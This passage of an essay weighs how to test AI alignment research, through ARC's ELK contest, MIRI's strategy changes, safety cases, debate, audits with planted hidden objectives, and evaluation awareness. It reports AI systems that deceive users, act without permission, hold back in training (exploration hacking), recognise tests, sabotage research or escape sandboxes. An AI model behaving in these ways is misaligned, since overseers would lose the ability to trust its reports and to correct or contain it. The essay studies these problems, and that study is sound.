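| Have a person plan the tampering in secret and label the result | A reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer |
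| Use AI assistants to teach people more about the world first | Training a prediction model may uncover facts more cheaply than any science people can follow |
| Have people adopt the best model of the world that a search can find | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" |
| Penalize answers that don't fit together across many cases | A reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to people |

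The secret tampering illustrates how a round goes. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the plan for the theft uses number 9. An observer who thought only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would conclude that nothing was wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, which favors the direct translator. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates someone who patiently checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter does well in training but would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

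The breaker won the round about AI assistants because the method could require too much computing power. ARC wanted a method that took only slightly more computing power than training the unsafe system. Even if the assistants could eventually teach people everything the prediction model had learned, the breaker still won if this took many times as much.

### Why no proposal can finally pass

One good counterexample is enough to defeat a strategy, but a strategy with no known counterexample may still fail on a case nobody has thought of yet.

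Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end either with a strategy that seemed to work on paper and was ready for practical tests, or with a case that defeated every strategy they could think of and made them doubt that the problem had a solution. Both endings depend on what a few people can think of. Testers can use a long run of safe answers to put a limit on the rate of unsafe ones, but a month without a counterexample gives no such limit, especially if the same people propose the strategies and look for the counterexamples.

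The game is also much stricter than real life, because a strategy fails if it would go wrong even in a world that never arises. ARC chose this standard because it feared that methods that worked for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning. Under this standard, good strategies probably fail about as often as bad ones. In the invented $50 million program, an exam like that was worse than no exam.

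The counterexamples are more useful than the verdicts because each one showed the builder what the next strategy had to handle. The team could also reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to program and test one.

Christiano and colleagues largely agreed with the many machine-learning researchers who had told them that alignment theory lacked good feedback, and they expected many of its questions to turn out to be badly posed. They defended the game by arguing that either side can demand more detail and that an idea fails if nobody can make it precise. Theorists can therefore find out that they are wrong, although they also have to judge who won. ARC did not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone had solved it.

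The team also made forecasts, which few of the programs in the earlier cases did. It was optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem was hard, a forecast that would have been hard to get wrong. Christiano's own estimates were better. He gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the whole picture. But nobody wrote down what would count as such progress, or what ARC would do if it didn't happen.

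### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the game to the public. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies submitted by February 15, 2022. An entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve ELK. This was a clever way to create a midterm exam, in Heilmeier's sense, for a problem nobody knows how to solve.

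The contest also got harder as it went on. If ARC answered an idea by posting a new counterexample, later entries had to handle that one too, so a strategy that would have won in January could fail in February. ARPA-E's battery targets, by contrast, did not change as the market overtook them. ARC still made the decisions at its own discretion, and it warned that the rules were not fully precise.

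The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. One of the earliest prizes, for $5,000, went to David Dalrymple, who later designed Safeguarded AI. No proposal won $50,000, the amount offered for an idea that was new to ARC and either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break.

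The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. The reasoning was that the human simulator answers "yes, the diamond is there" whenever the video looks normal, while the direct translator's answer depends on what happened. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that treats the prediction model's internal state as a random number and uses it to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary a lot but would not depend on what happened to the diamond.

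Other people suggested having the AI propose an experiment that would expose the tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a case in which this fails because the AI has also tampered with the sensors that record the result, so every experiment would seem to show that all was well.

The failure of 197 proposals is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, because a major purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand it, and most of them had a few weeks. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* praised the contest for asking for a single "move and counter-move" in a game instead of the solution to an overwhelming problem. This made the contest a good way to find people talented at the work, and finding them was probably more useful to ARC than any of the entries.

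### After the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had told entrants that better training data alone probably wouldn't be enough. It suspected that a solution would have to "open up the black box" and score something about the model's internal structure as well as its answers. ARC's own research moved toward mathematics, and after the contest it published a paper on the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described making this idea precise as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. By mid-2024 Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

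Other groups have continued to work on ELK. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats it as a practical project to find out what language models believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives the most direct theoretical result, a proof that a large class of strategies can't be relied on.

In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an AI system answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers reward correct answers about these measurements. Then somebody asks whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. An honest system gives its best guess, but another might give whatever answer its evaluators would accept as true. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about the system's behavior guarantees an honest system, even if all the feedback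 is correct.

The theorem makes ARC's early observation about the two reporters precise and extends it to every strategy of the same kind. Counterexamples had defeated such strategies only one or a few at a time. The theorem is also a partial version of ARC's second ending. However, it rules out only a guarantee of honesty, and a strategy that almost always produced an honest system would still be extremely valuable. It also does not rule out strategies that use the model's internal structure, which ARC had recommended four years earlier. Friedl and colleagues started from a formal definition of ELK, so theorists did not need a solution before they could define the problem.

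### Agent foundations

MIRI took a broader approach to theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment.

From 2013 its main research was on agent foundations. The aim was to understand how any agent reasons, plans and models itself, well enough to know what would make a very capable AI system safe. One question was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. Another was when an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The answers were mostly definitions, theorems and new ways of framing a problem. For example, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how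 to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

MIRI had a strong answer to "Who cares?", since it expected badly aligned AI to cause human extinction. Its answer to Heilmeier's question about midterm and final exams was much weaker. Any single proof could turn out to be wrong, but no theorem could show how far the whole effort had come toward its aim.

### The failure MIRI announced in 2020

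MIRI's best-known admission of failure was about different work, a set of engineering-heavy projects that became its main effort in 2017. It kept most of them secret. Nate Soares, its executive director, said the part that excited him most was an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that would not depend on today's machine learning.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He could not say whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult or the theory was wrong. He judged it a failure partly because it was slow, since he thought the field was working to a deadline and a slow project was no better than a failed one.

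MIRI admitted the failure openly and held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because its research was in transition. But it gave outsiders almost nothing to check. A year earlier, it had reported "steady progress" but also disappointment with the concrete results. In its fundraiser that December, MIRI (2019) reported on numerical targets for donations and hiring. It had aimed in 2017 to add around ten researchers in two years and had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February. Donors could see that the institute was growing, but they could not judge from either figure whether the research was working.

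Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale during these years, and the 2020 announcement did not end it.

### The change of strategy in 2024

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, gave two main reasons. Technical progress on alignment had been small compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than he expected. Language models had also surprised some of the staff. In a fall 2023 poll of most of the institute's researchers, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

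In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it doubted humanity would solve alignment in time. That June, it announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this type of research to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered refocusing the team or making it a separately funded group, but decided against both. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar".

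MIRI had therefore changed its estimate of how much time the research had left, but the team had not failed any exam. Similarly, faster AI progress had led ARIA to cancel its machine-learning competition.

### Would a stopping rule have ended the work sooner?

A stopping rule would probably have helped with the secret projects. Suppose MIRI had decided in 2017 to stop unless it had a concrete result by the end of 2019. By its own account, the results were disappointing that December, so the rule would have ended the projects about a year earlier. MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million on all its work in 2020, so the rule would have saved a few million dollars at most, along with a year of several researchers' time. In hindsight, stopping then would have been right, since the extra year brought only more pessimism.

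A written rule might also have helped Soares explain the failure. At the start, he could have recorded what he would expect to see if the theory was sound but the team was slow, and later compared that with what happened.

A stopping rule based on concrete results would never have ended agent foundations, because the team regularly produced papers and new frameworks, but a rule based on time might have. MIRI could have decided in advance to close the team once most of its researchers expected general AI within ten years. The 2023 poll met that condition, and the team left less than a year later, so the rule would have ended the program at about the same time.

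It is harder to say whether this was right. If AI had a 50% chance of taking more than nine years, theory that needed nine more years had an even chance of being ready in time. The deadline would have halved the theory's value, which is not enough on its own to justify closing the team. Soares and Yudkowsky must have thought that the research needed much longer, was unlikely to succeed even with enough time, or was a worse use of MIRI's attention than policy. MIRI said that policy was very unlikely to work but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to, and no exam could have settled a comparison between such small chances.

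The two options are also connected in a way that weakens the case for closing the team. If governments did halt AI progress, theorists would have the time they now lack, and somebody would still need to work out how to make AI safe. Soares and Yudkowsky, however, think people should use that period to find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting alignment. Lisa Thiergart, who commented on the 2024 update, disagreed with its priorities and thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run.

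Abram Demski, a member of the team, continued his research after the closure ended his salary. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that several people inside and outside the institute had advised him to continue roughly what he was doing. He and apparently some of his colleagues still did not think the research was a mistake.

### Do exams draw researchers away from the central problem?

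In the same 2024 update, MIRI wrote that the alignment field mostly either works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away. Bourgon didn't blame exams for this, but they could contribute. Researchers who must show measurable progress will choose problems where they can measure it on today's models, in which the most worrying situation can't fully arise. They then make real progress, but on problems that omit the concern that motivated the research.

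The cases so far partly support this. The weak-to-strong experiments needed correct answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman system's work. DARPA's AI researchers in the 1970s got clear exams by working on narrower problems than the ones they cared about.

The opposing argument is that work with no way to fail looks the same as work that is going nowhere. With MIRI's secret projects, for example, donors saw for almost three years roughly what they would have seen if the projects had been going well. Demski thinks the secrecy itself slowed MIRI down considerably, because research that outsiders can't read gets less feedback.

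In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked which of its projects had been great successes and how it could tell. An employee, giving his own opinion, called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Influence on other researchers is some evidence of quality but a poor proxy for progress toward safe AI, since a field can adopt a framework that turns out to be a dead end.

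ELK is a useful test of both arguments because ARC got a theoretical exam without making the problem easy. ARC did narrow the problem, however. Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside several subjects, including the complexity of human values, the meaning of agency and the choice of a decision theory. Much of MIRI's work is on these subjects. Christiano and colleagues expected some of the problems to come back later and thought they would be easier to solve in a concrete situation. A critic at MIRI could reasonably reply that ARC had postponed the hardest questions.

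But the part that ARC kept was still very hard, and it included the situation that experiments leave out, in which an AI system knows more than the people questioning it. If the exam distorted ARC's research, it probably did so in the opposite direction, by making the team spend time on cases that may never occur. So needing an exam doesn't always lead researchers to easier problems, at least when they can invent an exam that doesn't rely on existing models.

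Agent foundations might have borrowed the method in places. Demski's main research program is about when an agent that can modify itself will keep its safe properties. One person could propose a set of conditions for this, and another could look for an agent that meets them all and still becomes dangerous. It is much harder to see how the method would work for a question such as what an agent is, because the two people would first have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer.

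One commenter on MIRI's update defended this kind of question by pointing to the history of physics. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly traveled through, before Einstein showed that they were thinking about space and time the wrong way. Such work can look like no progress until it suddenly makes sense to everyone else. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and wanted more people with different assumptions.

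This is a good argument against reading much into a few years without results, but it applies equally to researchers who will never find anything. If nobody can tell after two years which researchers will eventually succeed, a midterm at that point doesn't help. A funder would do better to give several theorists with different assumptions a fixed sum for a fixed number of years, and to require anyone who wants more money to justify the work again as if it were new.

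## Safety cases as a final exam for alignment

A funder who makes theorists justify their work every few years needs some idea of what the work should eventually produce. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument to which ARIA's proofs might contribute. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

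A safety case makes a definite claim that a reader could reject, which most alignment research does not. OpenAI's Superalignment team had promised evidence that would convince other researchers, and a safety case is one form that evidence could take, though nobody specified the form.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with one claim about one system in one setting, for example that an AI agent will not cause serious harm when a company uses it for research. The writer keeps breaking this into smaller claims until each rests on something a reader can inspect, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. Engineers call this layout claims, arguments and evidence. The arguments link one level to the next, and the writer has to justify each of them.

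- A decomposition splits a claim into parts. She explains why the parts cover the whole.
- A substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. She explains why the easier claim keeps what matters.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to a piece of evidence. She explains why the evidence is good enough.

She also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and records what she has done about each.

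A proxy can enter a safety case through substitution, where the writer replaces a hard claim with an easier one. The method allows this, but the writer has to do it openly. If Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written a safety case around its autoencoders in 2024, it would have had to explain why a lower error brought anyone closer to detecting deception.

Developers can at first argue that an AI system is safe by showing that it is unable to do serious harm. Once it is able, they can show that their safeguards would stop it even if it tried. In an alignment safety case, they argue that the system could cause egregious harm but won't. The first two arguments don't require the system to be aligned, so developers need alignment research most when both have stopped working. That makes the alignment safety case a natural end point for the research, though each new model or use would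 need its own case.

### An AI researcher in a sealed data center

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote the first detailed sketch of such a case, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They worked mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Many of the sketch's details are hypothetical, and they did not think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques.

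In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it work for perhaps 12 hours on what would take humans one or two weeks. They then take out something like a research paper and reset the data center. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

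People may not be able to judge such a paper, so the developers train the system through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the sketch, proposed with two colleagues in 2018. It works roughly like this:

1. One AI debater argues for an answer, and another looks for what is wrong with it.
2. They pick one disputed step of the argument and debate that, then one part of that step, and so on until the remaining question is small enough for a person to judge.
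3. A judge decides that small question. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates human judges. Training then rewards the winner.

An argument for a false answer should contain a false step, and a good opponent will lead the judge to it. The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which move was best, even though nobody plays out the alternatives.

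Debate fails if a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side could find in a reasonable time, a problem that earlier experiments with human debaters had run into. Buhl and colleagues therefore chose a version in which one debater breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

The new version works only if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion, a condition called stability. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps and fails if any of them is false. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. If each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has about a 37% chance. Hardly anyone can estimate probabilities that precisely, so a debate about this argument would end without an answer. That is safe, but the system would be of little use if it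 happened with most research questions.

The whole case depends on four claims.

| Claim | Planned support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught both debaters to play close to their best | A proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power; signs that training has leveled off | No way to show that the models haven't held something back |
| Debaters this good give wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the debate method; trials of human judges on questions with known answers | No evidence of stability |
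| The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the system is in use | Continued training on the same rewards | Works only where mistakes are affordable |
| At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | No figures |

Buhl and colleagues call the gap in the first row major. A model could avoid ever trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never strengthens that strategy. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that would reveal something it is hiding. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One test is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that debater probably wasn't holding back. Another is to let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and treat its best result as the minimum the new model should reach.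 Nobody knows how to turn these ideas into a guarantee.

Buhl and colleagues left the evidence box empty for both stability and their belief that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from reaching good play, which they admit is mostly a hunch. These gaps show a funder where work is missing more exactly than most research proposals do.

### How many mistakes are too many

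The last claim depends on the number of wrong actions. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in a 12-hour run and one in 1,000 is wrong, for a total of 10. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every error does as much damage as it could. If sabotaging a paper without detection takes at least 50 wrong actions, the run is probably safe. If one action in 100 is wrong, there will be about 100 wrong actions and the argument fails. The sketch gives no values for the error rate or the number of actions that sabotage would take, so nobody can do this calculation for a real system yet.

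Wrong actions can also cluster in some runs without raising the average error rate. Over 1,000 such runs, a rate of one in 1,000 allows 10,000 wrong actions, which is enough for 200 runs with 50 each. The developers would have to show that the limit holds within every run and that the system can't coordinate across runs. Resetting the data center is meant to prevent that coordination.

Buhl and colleagues worked out the argument only for sabotage. They left for later the risks of malicious code leaving in the system's output and of the system escaping. Escape has since become less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models, to contain its most capable ones. It now considers it responsible to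 train them without live internet access, much as in the sketch, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

### Debate and the eight questions

Buhl and colleagues wrote a sketch, not a grant application, so they did not need to answer all of Heilmeier's questions, though a funder would still have to ask them.

| Question | Answer for debate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Train an AI research assistant to give correct answers, even when people can't check them | Firm |
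| Current practice | People rate the answers, which stops working once they can't judge them | Firm |
| What is new, and why it should work | A form of debate that should defeat arguments with hidden flaws, if stability holds, the judges are good and the models don't hold back | Conditional |
| Who cares | AI companies that want to use such a system for alignment research; anyone at risk from stronger systems, if the argument extends to them | Conditional |
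| Risks | A list of what could defeat the claims, with research directions | Firm |
| Cost | None given | Missing |
| Time | None given | Missing |
| Exams | Final exam: the four claims, without pass marks | Conditional |
| | Midterm exam: none | Missing |

The aim is firm partly because Buhl and colleagues replaced the goal people want, a system that will not sabotage research, with a system that gives correct answers. A paper could contain only true statements and still mislead readers through what it emphasizes or leaves out. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and list the step from honesty to alignment among their open problems. The substitution seems reasonable to me for questions such as how to store data efficiently, and more doubtful for questions about which research to do next.

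The answer to the catechism's question about importance is conditional, because the argument works only where a few mistakes are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues say this is probably not true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their main hope is that early systems, under careful restrictions, could do the alignment research that later systems need, so the benefit depends on what that research finds.

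A midterm for debate would not be hard to design. In earlier experiments, debate helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but so far it has not reliably helped when the debaters had little or no such advantage. The second case matters because a superhuman system might outperform its judges by reasoning better about the same facts. An examiner could take questions with known answers, give the judge and the debaters the same information, and require debate to raise the judge's accuracy by an agreed amount. If two or three successive improved versions failed, the funder would stop paying for debate as a general method. Like the weak-to-strong score, this exam would be more useful for dropping a method than for certifying one.

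### What the Alignment Project asks

The UK AI Security Institute based the alignment part of its research agenda on the sketch. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) introduced a global fund of over £15 million for outside research. In the first round, the Institute and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000, with a maximum of £1 million per project.

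Two of the UK AI Security Institute's criteria correspond closely to questions in the catechism. The first, "pathways for impact", is a version of "Who cares?", including how the findings will reach people who can use them and how the research fits the needs of industry or regulators. The second is whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver, which covers expertise, track record, roles and a well-justified budget. An applicant could satisfy both without saying which result would show that her idea was wrong.

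Milestones can matter less for short projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether the "four-to-six-month project duration" is a strict limit. At that length, the end of a grant serves as a midterm for the line of research, provided somebody uses the result to decide on the next grant. Under a different program, the *AISI Challenge Fund*, the Institute may pay part of a grant only after the team reaches a milestone, and it decides this case by case.

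The Institute could ask applicants which claim in a safety case their project would support or which defeater it would rule out, and what result would make them give up. This would be a better question than a general one about milestones. A project on exploration hacking, for instance, could try to catch a model trained to hold back. Some useful projects may not belong to any existing safety case, but the Institute could let those applicants explain why.

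### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues training any frontier model with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

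The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the alignment part of OpenAI's guidelines, which apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of the finished model. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks by reviewing the training data by hand and with AI agents, and by adjusting the graders to penalize cheating. They should also track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what people are looking for.

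A company can do these things now, whereas much of the evidence for the debate case doesn't exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, approved of the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. To turn the list into a safety case, OpenAI would also need to explain why the items cover the whole danger.

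The guidelines are stronger on stopping. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. Unlike ARPA-E's milestones, the automatic pause is a stopping rule in the strict sense, although it interrupts a run without ending it.

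OpenAI also let alignment tests affect a release decision when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse on them than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Using the predecessor's result as the pass mark is easy, but it can't show that either model is safe enough. The decision to stop was also easier than most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a normal product decision, since the model would not have been good for users.

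By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The company acknowledged that this slowed releases. It also wrote that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment. Its current safety cases therefore probably rest mainly on the claim that the safeguards would stop a misaligned model. An alignment safety case would have to show that the model is safe without relying on those safeguards.

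*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the field more broadly. Engineers in established industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly used them to justify deploying a system that already exists. OpenAI's requirement during training partly answers this criticism. So does the debate sketch, which covers the training method and the conditions of use, and which Buhl and colleagues wrote before anyone had built the system.

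OpenAI has since proposed an exam for the whole industry. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models. Monitoring is easier to test than alignment because testers can insert bad behavior and count how much the monitors catch. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the levels. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures for its main measure of capability, because they come from internal code.

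Altman and Brockman added that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a convincing alignment safety case would still not show that the system was safe to build.

### Why a radar test is easier

An AI model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, whereas an aircraft has the same radar cross-section whether or not anyone is measuring it. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that it can make a model look better than it is.

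*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite in OpenAI's tests of agents. It compares decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how an agent responded to a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

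The six models behaved better at work than in the exam, which is fairly good news about them. But the exam was flawed, because the score depended partly on whether the model guessed what the examiners wanted. A safety case can't correct for this with a fixed margin, because the error went in opposite directions at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so examiners have to keep rebuilding their tests.

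Real use can't replace the tests, because most of what happens there is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues suggest a formula for how much a debate-trained system could lose compared with a perfectly aligned one. The loss would be at most on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost, k is how long the system runs before developers retrain it, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first part grows more slowly than the number of decisions, since retraining keeps correcting the system. The second part grows in proportion. But ρ multiplies both. If a bad decision wastes a day of computing, the limit is reassuring. If it causes a catastrophe, the limit is worthless, and retraining comes too late.

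A good record on low-stakes decisions may not carry over to high-stakes ones either. An embezzler waiting for a large transfer has no reason to steal from petty cash. Testers can stage situations in which the model seems to have a chance to do great harm, but real ones are rare, so a model that is good at recognizing tests will probably be most suspicious of such situations. Buhl and colleagues hope to check several possible actions before the system takes one, and to find methods that reveal the contexts in which a model would behave badly, but they are far from confident in either idea.

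Training can also make a test less informative. A company whose model fails will want to fix the problem, and the quickest way may be to train the model on something like the test. OpenAI hopes to put the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra through more reinforcement learning. If that training included the deception tests the model failed, passing them later would be much weaker evidence than failing them was. Developers can hide some tests, as Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents, but each time someone changes the model in response to a hidden test's results, a little information about the test leaks into the model.

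Debate can't avoid this, because it works by training against the judge. Random mistakes by the judge should average out over many rounds, but the debaters will exploit any consistent weakness, including unknown human biases. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They can check judges in mathematics, where the answers are known, but people who judge mathematics well may still judge research plans badly.

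### Exams with a known answer

One response to these problems is to test the auditors by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking other teams to find it, which researchers call an auditing game. As with the lying models that Leike planned at OpenAI, the testers know the answer before the search begins, so an auditor who fails can't convince anyone that she passed. The model may also recognize the audit and try to conceal its objective, but this makes the game more realistic and doesn't invalidate the result.

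The rules determine what the game measures. Auditors who can only chat with the model have a much harder job than those who can search its training data, and their position is closer to that of an outsider examining a commercial product. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for bad behavior in its own audits, and the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна reports a similar caution from the company in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. OpenAI says the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

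A few successes are also weak evidence that auditors are reliable. Suppose auditors play four games and find the objective every time. Auditors who succeed only 47% of the time would still win four in a row about once in 20 attempts, so four wins rule out only success rates below about 47% at 95% confidence. Showing a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 wins in a row.

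The bigger uncertainty is whether a flaw that nobody planted is as easy to find. Someone chose the planted objective, and the training that produced it was probably short and concentrated. An unplanned objective might build up from many small mistakes in the rewards and have no simple description. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden objective, and auditors search for one and find nothing. If auditors find such objectives 80% of the time, as they did with planted ones, the chance falls to about 2%. If they find unplanned ones only 30% of the time, it falls only to about 7%. The auditing game measured the detection rate only for planted objectives, so the writer of a safety case can't get the rate for unplanned ones from it.

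Some unplanned flaws are easy to find. OpenAI's ordinary tests caught the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. Examiners could make planted flaws more like unplanned ones, for example by putting a realistic mistake in the rewards of a normal training run and letting flaws develop from it. They could then compare how often auditors find these flaws with how often they find flaws planted directly. If the success rate drops sharply as the flaws become more natural, developers writing a safety case should assume that it drops further for unplanned flaws.

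The next large audit has no known answer. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz reports the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers.
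- Strong tests and attempts to provoke such behavior don't produce it.
- Models have not tried it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims could form the upper levels of an alignment safety case. But if Apollo finds nothing, readers won't know how likely it was to find a flaw if there was one. OpenAI could include a model with a planted flaw among those it gives Apollo, without saying which one, and publish whether Apollo caught it. It would be better for another of the outside groups to plant the flaw, because OpenAI has an interest in how the audit turns out.

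Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, which had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
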